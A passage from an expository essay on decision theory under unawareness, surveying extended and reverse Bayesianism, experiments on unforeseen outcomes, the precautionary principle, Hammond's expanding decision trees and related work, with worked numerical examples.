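New possibilities often arrive with evidence about them. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) gives the example of a patient who knows that he has one of three diseases, A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor calls to say that disease C has turned out to have two variants, and that tests have ruled out the second. The patient cannot condition on this in the usual way, because he never assigned a probability to the second variant.

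Under Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, the patient updates his beliefs in two steps. He first extends his old probabilities to the new distinction, for example by giving each variant 1/8. He then conditions as usual, removing the second variant and dividing the remaining probabilities by 7/8.

| | Before | With C split | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| Disease B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/7 |
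| Disease C, first variant | 1/4 in all | 1/8 | 1/7 |
| Disease C, second variant | | 1/8 | 0 |

He can split C however he likes. A rises to almost 2/3 if he thinks nearly all cases were of the second variant, and stays close to 1/2 if he thinks hardly any were. The rule gives a range for A, but it fixes the odds of A to B at 2 to 1, because the doctor's news rules out no part of either. In general, the odds between two old possibilities can change only if the news rules out part of at least one of them. If it rules out part of only one, the odds cannot shift against the other. Reverse Bayesianism for split states is the special case in which the news rules out nothing.

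The constraint almost disappears when the news concerns something the person had never considered. Suppose Clara, who had never thought about the age of the box, learns that the shop sells only antiques. Some battery-powered boxes are antique and some are not, and the same is true of boxes with springs, so the news rules out part of each possibility. Piermont shows that she may then adopt any new odds between battery and spring, as long as anything she gave zero probability stays at zero. He calls such news a paradigm shift and considers this freedom appropriate because nothing in her earlier beliefs connects a box's age with its contents.

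He also proves a result that bears on Mahtani's suggestion. If a person follows the rule through any finite series of discoveries and never meets evidence she had considered impossible, an observer can always find a single probability function from which all her beliefs would follow by ordinary conditioning. She will then seem to have had attitudes to the unforeseen possibilities from the beginning. But the observer can construct that function only after the discoveries, so she could not have used it in advance.

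### Replacing the prior

Clara's odds of 3 to 1 came from a list that turned out to be incomplete, so a surprise might reasonably make her doubt the odds as well. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, builds on a 2012 model by the economist Pietro Ortoleva, in which a person has several candidate priors, with a degree of confidence in each, and acts on the one she trusts most. If an event occurs whose probability under that prior met a given threshold, she updates the prior by Bayes's rule. If the probability was below the threshold, she revises her confidence in all the candidates and switches to the one she now trusts most.

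Yudkowsky's reaction to the hole in the sky lacked this kind of rule. Suppose someone has nearly complete confidence in an ordinary prior, which gives such a hole a one in a trillion chance, and one in a million confidence in a strange prior, which gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance. When the sky opens, she multiplies her confidence in each prior by the chance it gave the hole. The result is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁹, for the strange prior and about 10⁻¹² for the ordinary one, so she switches to the strange prior. Before the sky opens, she acts on the ordinary prior alone. Her one in a million confidence in the strange prior is then not multiplied by the mugger's enormous numbers, and she keeps her five dollars if the ordinary prior makes his offer worthless. The drawbacks are that somebody has to choose the threshold for switching, and that she ignores a possibility she knows she would take seriously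 if the sky opened tomorrow. She must also have the strange prior ready beforehand.

Schipper extends the model so that merely becoming aware of a new possibility makes a person reconsider, even if no event occurs. Suppose she has 90 percent confidence in a prior that makes p and not-p equally probable, and 10 percent in one that makes p twice as probable as not-p. She then becomes aware of a further question, q, which divides both p and not-p into finer cases. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how to split their probabilities, so each prior may have several successors. If the first prior has ten, with 9 percent confidence each, and the second has one, with 10 percent, she now trusts the second prior's successor most, and her odds for p move from even to 2 to 1. An outsider would see her violate reverse Bayesianism, although every step at the level of the priors preserved the old ratios.

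Schipper considers this fitting for ideas that transform how someone sees the world, and finds plain reverse Bayesianism more plausible for ordinary ones. The example does not quite support that view. Nothing about q counted against her favourite prior, and its successors still have 90 percent of the probability between them. She abandoned it because that probability was split among more successors. Someone who averaged over all the successors would hardly have changed their beliefs. Ortoleva's version gives a better reason for switching, since an event that the old prior made very improbable is evidence against that prior.

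### Cobras and sunrises

Joseph Halpern, Evan Piermont and Marie-Louise Vierø consider the more extreme case, in which nothing on the person's list can explain the evidence. In their model, from *Unintended Consequences*, an agent has beliefs about how actions cause results, and a fallback for every set of causal theories that might be left after a refutation. She updates by Bayes's rule as long as some theory she believes could explain the data, and otherwise switches to the fallback for the theories that remain.

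In their first example, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras, thinking people will hunt them for the money. He expects a utility of −1 if he offers the bounty, because he has to pay it, and −2 if he does nothing, because of the snakes. He has not considered that people might breed cobras to collect the bounty, and that some would escape. This happens, and his utility is −5. None of the theories he believed can explain the increase in snakes, so he falls back on one that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

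The second example is an imaginary tribe who get up before dawn every day to perform a ritual because they believe the sun would not rise without it. They expect a utility of 9 if they perform it and 0 if they don't. The sun rises every time, as their theory predicts, so they never learn that it would have risen anyway.

The governor and the tribe are both certain of something false. The governor discovered his mistake because the action he thought best had a result that contradicted his theory. The tribe's mistake persists because the only action that would reveal it is one they believe would be disastrous. Halpern and colleagues call the tribe's situation a steady state, in which the best action, given a person's beliefs, produces no evidence that would change those beliefs. They prove that an agent's beliefs eventually settle if chance plays no part and the true theory is among those she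 could fall back on, but the tribe's case shows that beliefs can settle on something false. Anna, who is certain that the energy box is a fake, is in the same position as the tribe if she can find out only by buying it.

Even a small doubt about the ritual could be reason enough for the tribe to skip it once. Suppose a sunrise is worth 10, the ritual takes effort worth 1, and missing a necessary ritual would lose only that day's sun. With 10,000 mornings ahead, the tribe should skip the ritual once if they give even a 1 in 1,100 chance that the sun does not depend on it, since if the sun rises anyway, they can save that effort every day afterwards. But that chance would not be nearly enough if they thought the sun might never return.

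Fallbacks do not help when data are improbable but not impossible. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can choose left or right. She believes that one pays off 75 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, but does not know which is which. Both actually pay off 50 percent of the time. If she stays with the right, she wins half the time and becomes convinced that the left is better, so she switches, and the same thing then happens with the left. She keeps switching forever and never reaches a fallback, because any sequence of wins and losses is possible under both theories. She could detect the mistake by checking whether her overall record is too improbable under both theories, a test similar to Ortoleva's threshold.

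The governor in the model recovers because Halpern and colleagues gave him the correct theory as his fallback. A real governor who saw more snakes would have to think of snake farms himself, which limits the model's use as advice. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the fallbacks as an analyst's description of how the agent will react rather than as beliefs the agent consciously holds.

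### The hidden urn

Becker, Melkonyan, Eugenio Proto, Andis Sofianos and Stefan Trautmann tested whether people keep the old odds. *Reverse Bayesianism* (2023), a conference presentation of their results, describes an experiment with 344 students in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. The students watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, without knowing these numbers. They stated how probable each prize was, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. The experimenters then revealed a second urn with 15 balls, all worth 15 tokens in some sessions and 375 in others, and emptied it into the first. The students stated their probabilities again.

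To surprise people without deceiving them, the experimenters told half the groups that the original urn held exactly two prizes, which was true, and did not mention that its contents might change. They warned the other groups that new balls might be added. The table gives the average change in the ratio between the probabilities each person assigned to the 80-token and 190-token prizes. The true ratio was 0.67 throughout.

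| Group | Students | Average change in ratio | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, new prize of 15 | 75 | 0.007 | 1.000 |
| No warning, new prize of 375 | 75 | −0.039 | 1.000 |
| Warning, new prize of 15 | 93 | 0.016 | 1.000 |
| Warning, new prize of 375 | 100 | −0.007 | 0.043 |

Only the last group departed from the rule by more than chance would easily explain. Its average hardly changed, but 61 students shifted their ratio in one direction and 29 in the other. Becker and colleagues conclude that behaviour conforms remarkably well to reverse Bayesianism. This conclusion is fair for the averages but less so for individuals, since only 68 of the 343 students in the table kept exactly the same ratio. The others shifted in both directions, and their shifts mostly cancelled out.

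The students also resembled Clara. Of the 193 who had been warned that new balls might be added, 182 gave the two known prizes probabilities that added up to exactly 100 percent, and only 6 gave a lower total. Some may have been describing the urn before any addition. But even after the surprise, when the urn might still have held something else, only 27 of the 193 left room for another prize. The warning did seem to raise the value they put on the gamble. Students who had heard it wanted 135 to 138 tokens on average to give up a draw, compared with 110 for the rest. Becker and colleagues read this as hope outweighing fear, though they caution that asking people for a selling price tends to inflate the value of uncertain prospects.

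A second experiment made new outcomes easier to expect. At Warwick Business School, 174 students drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns, which held two to four colours. After every draw they gave a probability for each colour seen so far and for "any other". When a new colour appeared, the ratios between the probabilities of the old colours again did not change systematically, after correction for multiple tests, although a button that refilled earlier answers may have helped keep them stable. About a third of the students still expected an unseen colour after 30 draws.

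When a colour previously covered by "any other" appeared, the students gave that colour and the remaining "any other" a higher combined probability than they had given "any other" before. Becker and colleagues attribute this to a known bias in which people judge a possibility more probable once its parts are spelled out. However, part of the increase was justified, because drawing a green marble is evidence that the urn contains green marbles.

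In both experiments the old contents remained in the urn, so keeping the old odds was correct. Unlike the man outside his friend's house, the students had no reason to suspect that the new possibility affected the relative odds of the old ones. The published version of the study, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), adds a situation in which the old regime might have been replaced by a different one. In that situation, participants eventually abandoned their model of the old world and adopted a completely different one.

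## Choosing while expecting the unexpected, 2013 to 2026

Nearly all the students who had heard that the urn might change assigned no probability to a new prize. To act consistently on the warning, a student would have had to assign it some probability and decide how much a new prize would be worth. Several economists and philosophers have tried to explain how a person can do this before learning what the surprise is.

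### A utility for "none of the above"

In Karni and Vierø's 2013 model, a person treats her present list of possible consequences as complete, no matter how often it has turned out to be incomplete before. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014; final version 2017) drops that assumption by adding a consequence, x, which stands for anything not already on the list.

Their example is a patient choosing between an established drug and a newly approved one that did better in trials. Each drug may succeed, fail, or have some long-term effect that nobody has thought of. A state specifies what both drugs would do, so there are nine states, and the patient can fully describe only four of them.

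Savage inferred utilities from preferences among acts that could attach any consequence to any state. But x cannot be attached to every state, because nobody can hand over "something you have never thought of" in a state where nothing new turns up. Karni and Vierø therefore allow x as a prize only in the states that involve a discovery, where one person can promise another whatever is discovered. They add a few axioms to the usual ones for expected utility. One requires that a person's ranking of prizes in the discovery states not depend on what she would receive in the other states. Her preferences then determine a probability for every state and a utility for x on the same scale as the utilities of success and failure.

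Suppose the patient gives success a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, and has these probabilities.

| | Success | Failure | Something unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established drug | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| New drug | 70% | 20% | 10% |

If u is the utility of something unforeseen, the new drug is worth 0.7 + 0.1u and the established drug 0.6, so she should take the new one if u is above −1. She should reject it only if the gap in utility between failure and the unforeseen effect is larger than the gap between success and failure. Under the 2013 model, she would have no third column for the unforeseen. With success and failure still at 7 to 2, the new drug would have a 78 percent chance of success, and she would take it without considering u.

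Karni and Vierø suggest that an observer could detect such a worry from her behaviour. If she would rather bet on the new drug's success than on the established drug's, but still takes the established drug, she must be allowing for something other than success and failure. The test is reasonable, but it shows only that her list of possible outcomes is longer than the observer's. A patient who had read about liver damage would make the same choices, and an observer who had forgotten about it would conclude that she was afraid of the unknown.

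In the model, a discovery can also change how much a person thinks is left to discover. Suppose other patients who take the new drug develop a rash that nobody had foreseen. If she thinks the rash was the main thing left to find, she might give it 7 percent and keep 3 percent for anything else. If she instead concludes that nobody understands the drug, she might give the rash 7 percent and raise "anything else" to 12 percent. Success and failure would then share the remaining 81 percent in their old ratio. Karni and Vierø compare the first reaction to the exploration of the Earth, where each new region left fewer to find. Their example of the second is the discovery of DNA's structure, which answered some questions and raised many more.

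Karni and Vierø interpret u as the patient's fear of the unknown or her excitement about it, and an observer can calculate u from her choices. But a patient who is still trying to choose wants to know how much fear is appropriate, and she cannot learn that from the model.

### Are surprises mostly bad?

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argued in 2013 that people who have often met with consequences they had not thought of have reason to expect more of them, and to expect unpleasant ones if most of the earlier ones were unpleasant. In a passage that Dominitz and Manski quote, they concluded that when regulators compare a well-understood option with one that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns", an analysis of the known risks alone will underestimate the cost of the second. Grant and Quiggin saw this as a case for the precautionary principle, which the European Commission had adopted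 in 2000. In the Commission's version, a policy that might harm the public or the environment should not go ahead while scientists disagree about it, though officials may review the decision when they learn more.

In a later model, Grant and Quiggin went further. As Karni and Vierø describe it, any act that might bring a bad surprise ranks below every act that can bring no surprise. A patient who followed this rule would refuse the new drug even if it cured nearly everyone and the established drug cured nobody. Like the buyer who ranked everything by the risk of death, she would violate the Archimedean axiom. If she decided that the established drug might also bring a bad surprise, both drugs would be in the lowest class, and she would choose between them by their known risks.

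The main objection to precaution of this kind is that surprises can be good, and that familiar options can bring bad ones. Iceland's first hydropower plant illustrates both. According to Steele and Stefánsson, some people in 1904 thought imported coal was a viable alternative. Coal was Europe's usual source of energy, so someone wary of the unknown might have preferred it. Hardly anyone considered that burning coal would warm the climate, which turned out to be one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower. The moth that Australians released in the 1920s also turned out well because it eradicated the cactus, although other animals imported to control pests caused serious trouble.

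The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection more generally in a passage that Hammond quotes. He argued that people find the precautionary principle appealing because they look at only one aspect of a situation. Once they consider all the risks, including those of doing nothing, the principle "provides no guidance at all".

Sunstein's objection works against a rule based only on the dangers of acting, but a person can apply Grant and Quiggin's reasoning to both acting and doing nothing. Steele and Stefánsson consider a plan to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, which nobody has tried on the necessary scale. Suppose a policymaker thinks the plan is better than doing nothing by 10 units on average in the events she has listed, and gives a 10 percent chance to something she has not listed. She should refrain only if the plan would be worse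 than doing nothing by more than 90 units on average in the unlisted events. Both outcomes in that comparison are unknown, because continued warming may also bring surprises. To justify refraining, she needs a reason to think that the surprises from acting would be much worse than those from doing nothing.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, also recommend drawing lessons from narrower classes of past cases. The unexpected results of interfering with the environment may usually have been bad, while those of changing careers are sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad. This seems clearly right, though a narrower class contains fewer cases, and a really new technology may not belong to any class with good records.

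Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had given a different reason for caution in 1974, which does not require surprises to be mostly bad. People who invest too little can usually invest more later, but they may never be able to undo an investment that turns out to be a mistake. Suppose developing a valley is worth 10 now or 9 next year, and there is a 10 percent chance that a discovery within the year will make the untouched valley worth 30. Developing it now yields 10, while waiting yields 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 30, or 11.1, so the chance of a good surprise justifies the delay. The chance of learning that the untouched valley is worth less than people thought does not change this result, because they could then develop it anyway.

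### Odysseus and the growing tree

Waiting is useful only if the person then reconsiders with a better list. Hammond's 2026 paper describes how someone could keep revising a list over a series of decisions. He represents a problem as a tree in which each fork is a choice or an event and each branch ends in a consequence. In practice, no tree can include everything, so he proposes a cycle of three steps.

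1. After each decision, cut away the parts of the tree that can no longer happen.
2. Add newly recognized possibilities to what is left.
3. Make the next decision by maximizing expected utility in the enlarged tree.

The first and third steps are routine. Cutting the tree back also frees some time and attention for the second step, which is the subject of the paper and which Hammond calls "enlivening" the tree. This step can add new consequences as well as new states that nobody could have listed in advance.

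Hammond's main example is Homer's story of Odysseus, who has to sail home past the island of the Sirens. Their singing makes sailors stay on the island until they die. Hammond draws four decision trees, each containing more than the last. The values in the table are illustrative: 5 for arriving late, 8 for arriving early, 10 for arriving early after hearing the song, and −100 for dying.

| What the tree includes | Best result of sailing near | Result of a detour | Best first move |
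|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes home | 8 | 5 | Sail near |
| The Sirens, whom no sailor has had the will to leave | −100 | 5 | Take the detour |
| Wax to block everyone's ears | 8 | 5 | Sail near |
| Wax for the crew, and ropes to tie Odysseus to the mast | 10 | 5 | Sail near |

The sailors whose bones lay on the island had made the best choice in the first tree and learned of the second too late. Odysseus learned all four trees from the sorceress Kirke before he sailed. The best first move changes between the first tree and the second, then changes back in the third, so a longer list does not always favour caution. A longer list can also contain new actions, and someone who only added dangers to the tree would have taken the detour and never heard the song.

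Hammond says nothing can be done about a surprise for which a person makes no allowance, and a surprise she can fully describe is just another branch. He is concerned with the cases in between. A sailor who suspects that the first tree leaves something out could add a fork on the way past the island, where either the voyage goes as expected or something else happens. Since the sailor cannot describe what would follow in the second case, that branch ends in a number instead of a consequence. The number is an estimate of the expected utility that a full analysis would give from there on.

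If the sailor gives the unknown event a 10 percent chance and a value of v, sailing near the island is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1v, or 7.2 + 0.1v. The detour, worth 5, is better if v is below −22. A sailor who had noticed that ships on the short route tended not to come back would have had good reason to set v lower than that, even without having heard of the Sirens.

Chess programs estimate such numbers because they cannot follow every line of play to the end. One common method plays many games from a given position, partly at random, and averages the results. Hammond also uses chess to show what happens when a player fails to revise a tree. In 2006 the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost a game to the computer program Deep Fritz because he overlooked a checkmate in one move. He had planned the losing move several turns earlier and rechecked the same line after every turn, without adding to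 his tree the threat that had since appeared.

A chess program can compare its estimates with the results of finished games, but nobody has a similar record for most unforeseen events. Hammond acknowledges that a fully rational person would need to justify the numbers at the ends of the cut branches, as well as her utilities and probabilities. His procedure also gives no general method for finding what to add at the second step. Odysseus learned this from Kirke, but without such an adviser, the best a person can do may be to look for missing possibilities before any choice that would be hard to reverse. Hammond describes an agency that, while analysing a plan to deepen a village well, realizes the well might draw water from under neighbouring villages. It can then consider paying for a groundwater survey before digging.

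### Degrees of membership

Karni and Vierø's x and Hammond's extra fork both need a probability. Dominitz and Manski want a method for people who do not feel able to supply one. They borrow an idea from fuzzy set theory and give each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1, rather than marking it as possible or impossible. A residual state, covering everything without a label, also gets a degree of membership.

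Unlike probabilities, degrees of membership need not add up to one, so a person can raise the membership of one state without lowering that of any other. This makes little difference to her choices if she multiplies the welfare in each state by its membership and adds up the results. When the memberships have a finite total, dividing each by that total gives ordinary probabilities that lead to the same choices.

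The proposal makes more difference under minimax regret, a rule that does not need probabilities. An action's regret in a given state is how far it falls short of the best available action in that state, and the rule is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest. In Dominitz and Manski's version, a person multiplies each regret by the state's membership before looking for the largest.

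They apply this to a doctor who must either monitor a patient or operate, and who thinks the chance of illness is either 10 or 60 percent. Monitoring is worth 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if the patient is ill, while operating is worth 0.7 in both cases. If the chance of illness is 10 percent, monitoring is worth 0.9, so operating has a regret of 0.2. If it is 60 percent, monitoring is worth 0.4 and has a regret of 0.3. Ordinary minimax regret therefore favours operating. But if the doctor gives the 60 percent figure a membership of 0.5, the regret of monitoring counts as 0.15, which is below the 0.2 for operating, and monitoring becomes the better choice.

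Dominitz and Manski tried the same weighting with maximin, the worst-case rule, and found that the combination fails. A state with a membership of zero contributes a weighted value of zero. If every result has a positive value, that zero is the worst result of every action, so a state that the person considers impossible would make all her options equally good.

### Precaution under minimax regret

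Using the residual state requires some estimate of welfare as well as a degree of membership. Dominitz and Manski require only bounds on how much better or worse one action could be than another. They illustrate this algebraically with the precautionary principle, and the following numbers fit their formulas.

A regulator must choose between a new method of pest control and an established one. There are two labelled states, each with a membership of 1. The new method is better by 10 in the first, and the established method by 4 in the second. The largest regret is therefore 4 for the new method and 10 for the established one, so the regulator should choose the new one. The regulator then adds a residual state in which the established method is better by between 0 and 50.

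| Membership of the residual state | Largest regret, new method | Largest regret, established method | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | New |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 | New |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 0.3 | 15 | 10 | Established |

Precaution wins once the residual state has a membership above 0.2. Adding up weighted welfare gives no answer in the last row, because the labelled states favour the new method by 6 and the residual state favours the established one by anything from 0 to 15, so the total could favour either. Minimax regret gives an answer because it uses only the worst case.

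The result depends on the assumption that surprises can only favour the established method. If either method could instead be better by up to 50 in the residual state, both have a largest regret of 15 at a membership of 0.3. Raising the membership further increases both figures equally, so the established method can at best tie. Sunstein's objection therefore applies here too, and the regulator still has to decide whether surprises from the new method would be worse than those from the established one.

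Another difficulty is that the bound of 50 affects the decision only through its product with the membership, so someone who persuaded the regulator that the harm could be 5,000 would need a membership of just over 0.002 to stop the new method. Unless membership falls as the claimed harm grows, the regulator is open to the tactic Pascal's mugger used, though here it favours doing nothing.

Dominitz and Manski's proposal is more useful for describing an incomplete list than for choosing the numbers. In their example from economics, a study of American monetary policy since 1960 treated the central bank as a Bayesian comparing three models of the economy. The study needed starting probabilities for the end of 1959, when economists had not yet developed two of the models, and it gave each of those two 1 percent. Dominitz and Manski say that both models belonged to the residual state at that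 time. They admit that people may find it hard to give that state a degree of membership, and plan to ask decision makers whether they can.

### Deferring to a more aware self

Steele and Stefánsson are more optimistic about ordinary probabilities. They point out that people already reason about vague possibilities. For example, someone deciding whether to cycle to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without considering collisions and swooping magpies separately. If she can give such an incident a probability and a value, she may be able to do the same for something she cannot yet describe.

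Their book proposes a rule to keep such probabilities consistent, called Awareness Reflection. If a person predicts that the only change between now and some later time will be that she becomes aware of more possibilities, her present probability for anything should equal the average of the probabilities she might have then, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. In symbols,

P(A) = P(Q₁) · Q₁(A) + … + P(Qₙ) · Qₙ(A),

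where Q₁ to Qₙ are the sets of beliefs she might later hold, and P(Q₁) is her present probability that she will hold the first. The idea is that she has no reason to distrust someone who is exactly like her but has thought of more. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had proposed a similar principle for ordinary learning in 1984.

Suppose someone deciding whether to go to the beach gives sun 40 percent, cloud 40 percent, and some kind of weather she has not thought of 20 percent. She expects that identifying the missing kind will leave her, with equal probability, at either 60 percent for sun and 20 for cloud or the reverse. The average is 40 percent for each, which matches her current probabilities, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection. But she is certain that the identification will change her odds between sun and cloud from even to 3 to 1 in favor of one or the other, which reverse Bayesianism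 forbids. Awareness Reflection is therefore the weaker requirement.

Steele and Stefánsson support it with a betting argument. Suppose she now gives sun a 50 percent chance but is sure she will give it 30 percent once she has thought of the missing kind of weather. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if it is sunny, and later buy it back for 30 cents. She loses 20 cents whatever the weather, and the bookmaker doesn't need to know what she has overlooked. If she is unsure how her beliefs will change, the bookmaker can add two side bets to cover the case where they change differently.

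The 2022 paper applies the same principle to the value of an unknown outcome, which the patient needs in order to choose between the two drugs. She can ask how she would rate an unforeseen effect once she knew what it was. Suppose that, going by earlier drugs, she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that she would rate it at −0.5 and a 20 percent chance that she would rate it at −5. She should now value it at 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × (−5), or −1.4. This is below her threshold of −1, so she should take the established drug. Steele and Stefánsson prefer this approach to treating u as a general liking or dislike of surprises, because this approach concerns the effect itself.

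The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can always make such estimates. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people things they could not have learned any other way. Until they have had the experience, they cannot judge what it would be worth to them and can only consider how much they value finding out. Steele and Stefánsson agree that such experiences reveal possibilities people could not have listed before. But they reply that people can still learn from similar people who have had the experience and from similar decisions in their own past.

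That is a good reply for parenthood, which billions of people have experienced, but it is much weaker for something nobody has tried. Steele and Stefánsson also acknowledge that the principle does not apply if the experience might distort her judgment, as a mind-altering drug could, or change her so much that she no longer has reason to defer to her later self. If she has no definite probabilities for her own future beliefs, the bookmaker has nothing to exploit. They concede that the version of the principle that concerns values may rarely apply.

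Another weakness is that any probabilities can satisfy the rule. If the beachgoer gives the missing weather 2 percent instead of 20, and expects to go on giving it 2 percent on average, she still satisfies the rule. Consistency with her own forecast is worth having, but it does not make either number right. Clara never noticed a gap in her list, so she has no forecast to be consistent with.

### Consequences nobody can foresee

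The need for a track record matters most to people who want to improve the distant future. In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni argued that these people are unaware of so many distant consequences of their actions that they have no guidance for their largest choices.

Dominitz and Manski's bounds show how this could happen. Suppose one donation does 100 units more good than another, counting only the consequences a donor can list. In the residual state, which has a weight of 0.001, either donation could be better by up to a million units. The unlisted consequences therefore add anything from −1,000 to +1,000 to the comparison. Since the known advantage of 100 lies well inside that range, the donor cannot rank the two donations.

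In an August 2026 reply, West treated unawareness as an unfinished computation whose result a person can estimate. Similarly, someone who has not worked out the millionth digit of π can still give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one in ten, and a chess player can evaluate a position without following every line of play. If the donor estimates that the unlisted consequences favour neither donation on average, those consequences contribute zero and the known 100 units determine the choice.

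Her estimate does not have to be exact. With a weight of 0.001, the first donation remains the better one as long as the unlisted consequences do not count against it by more than 100,000 units on average, which is a tenth of the largest possible amount. The dispute is therefore about whether she has any good reason to think the average lies within that limit. She can check that the computed digits of π are spread almost evenly, and a chess player has seen many games end. But nobody has watched two similar donations for a thousand years to see which did more good, so she may estimate zero only because she cannot think of a reason to expect anything else. That may be enough for someone who has to give the money to one or the other, but the patient has a much stronger reason for refusing the new drug.
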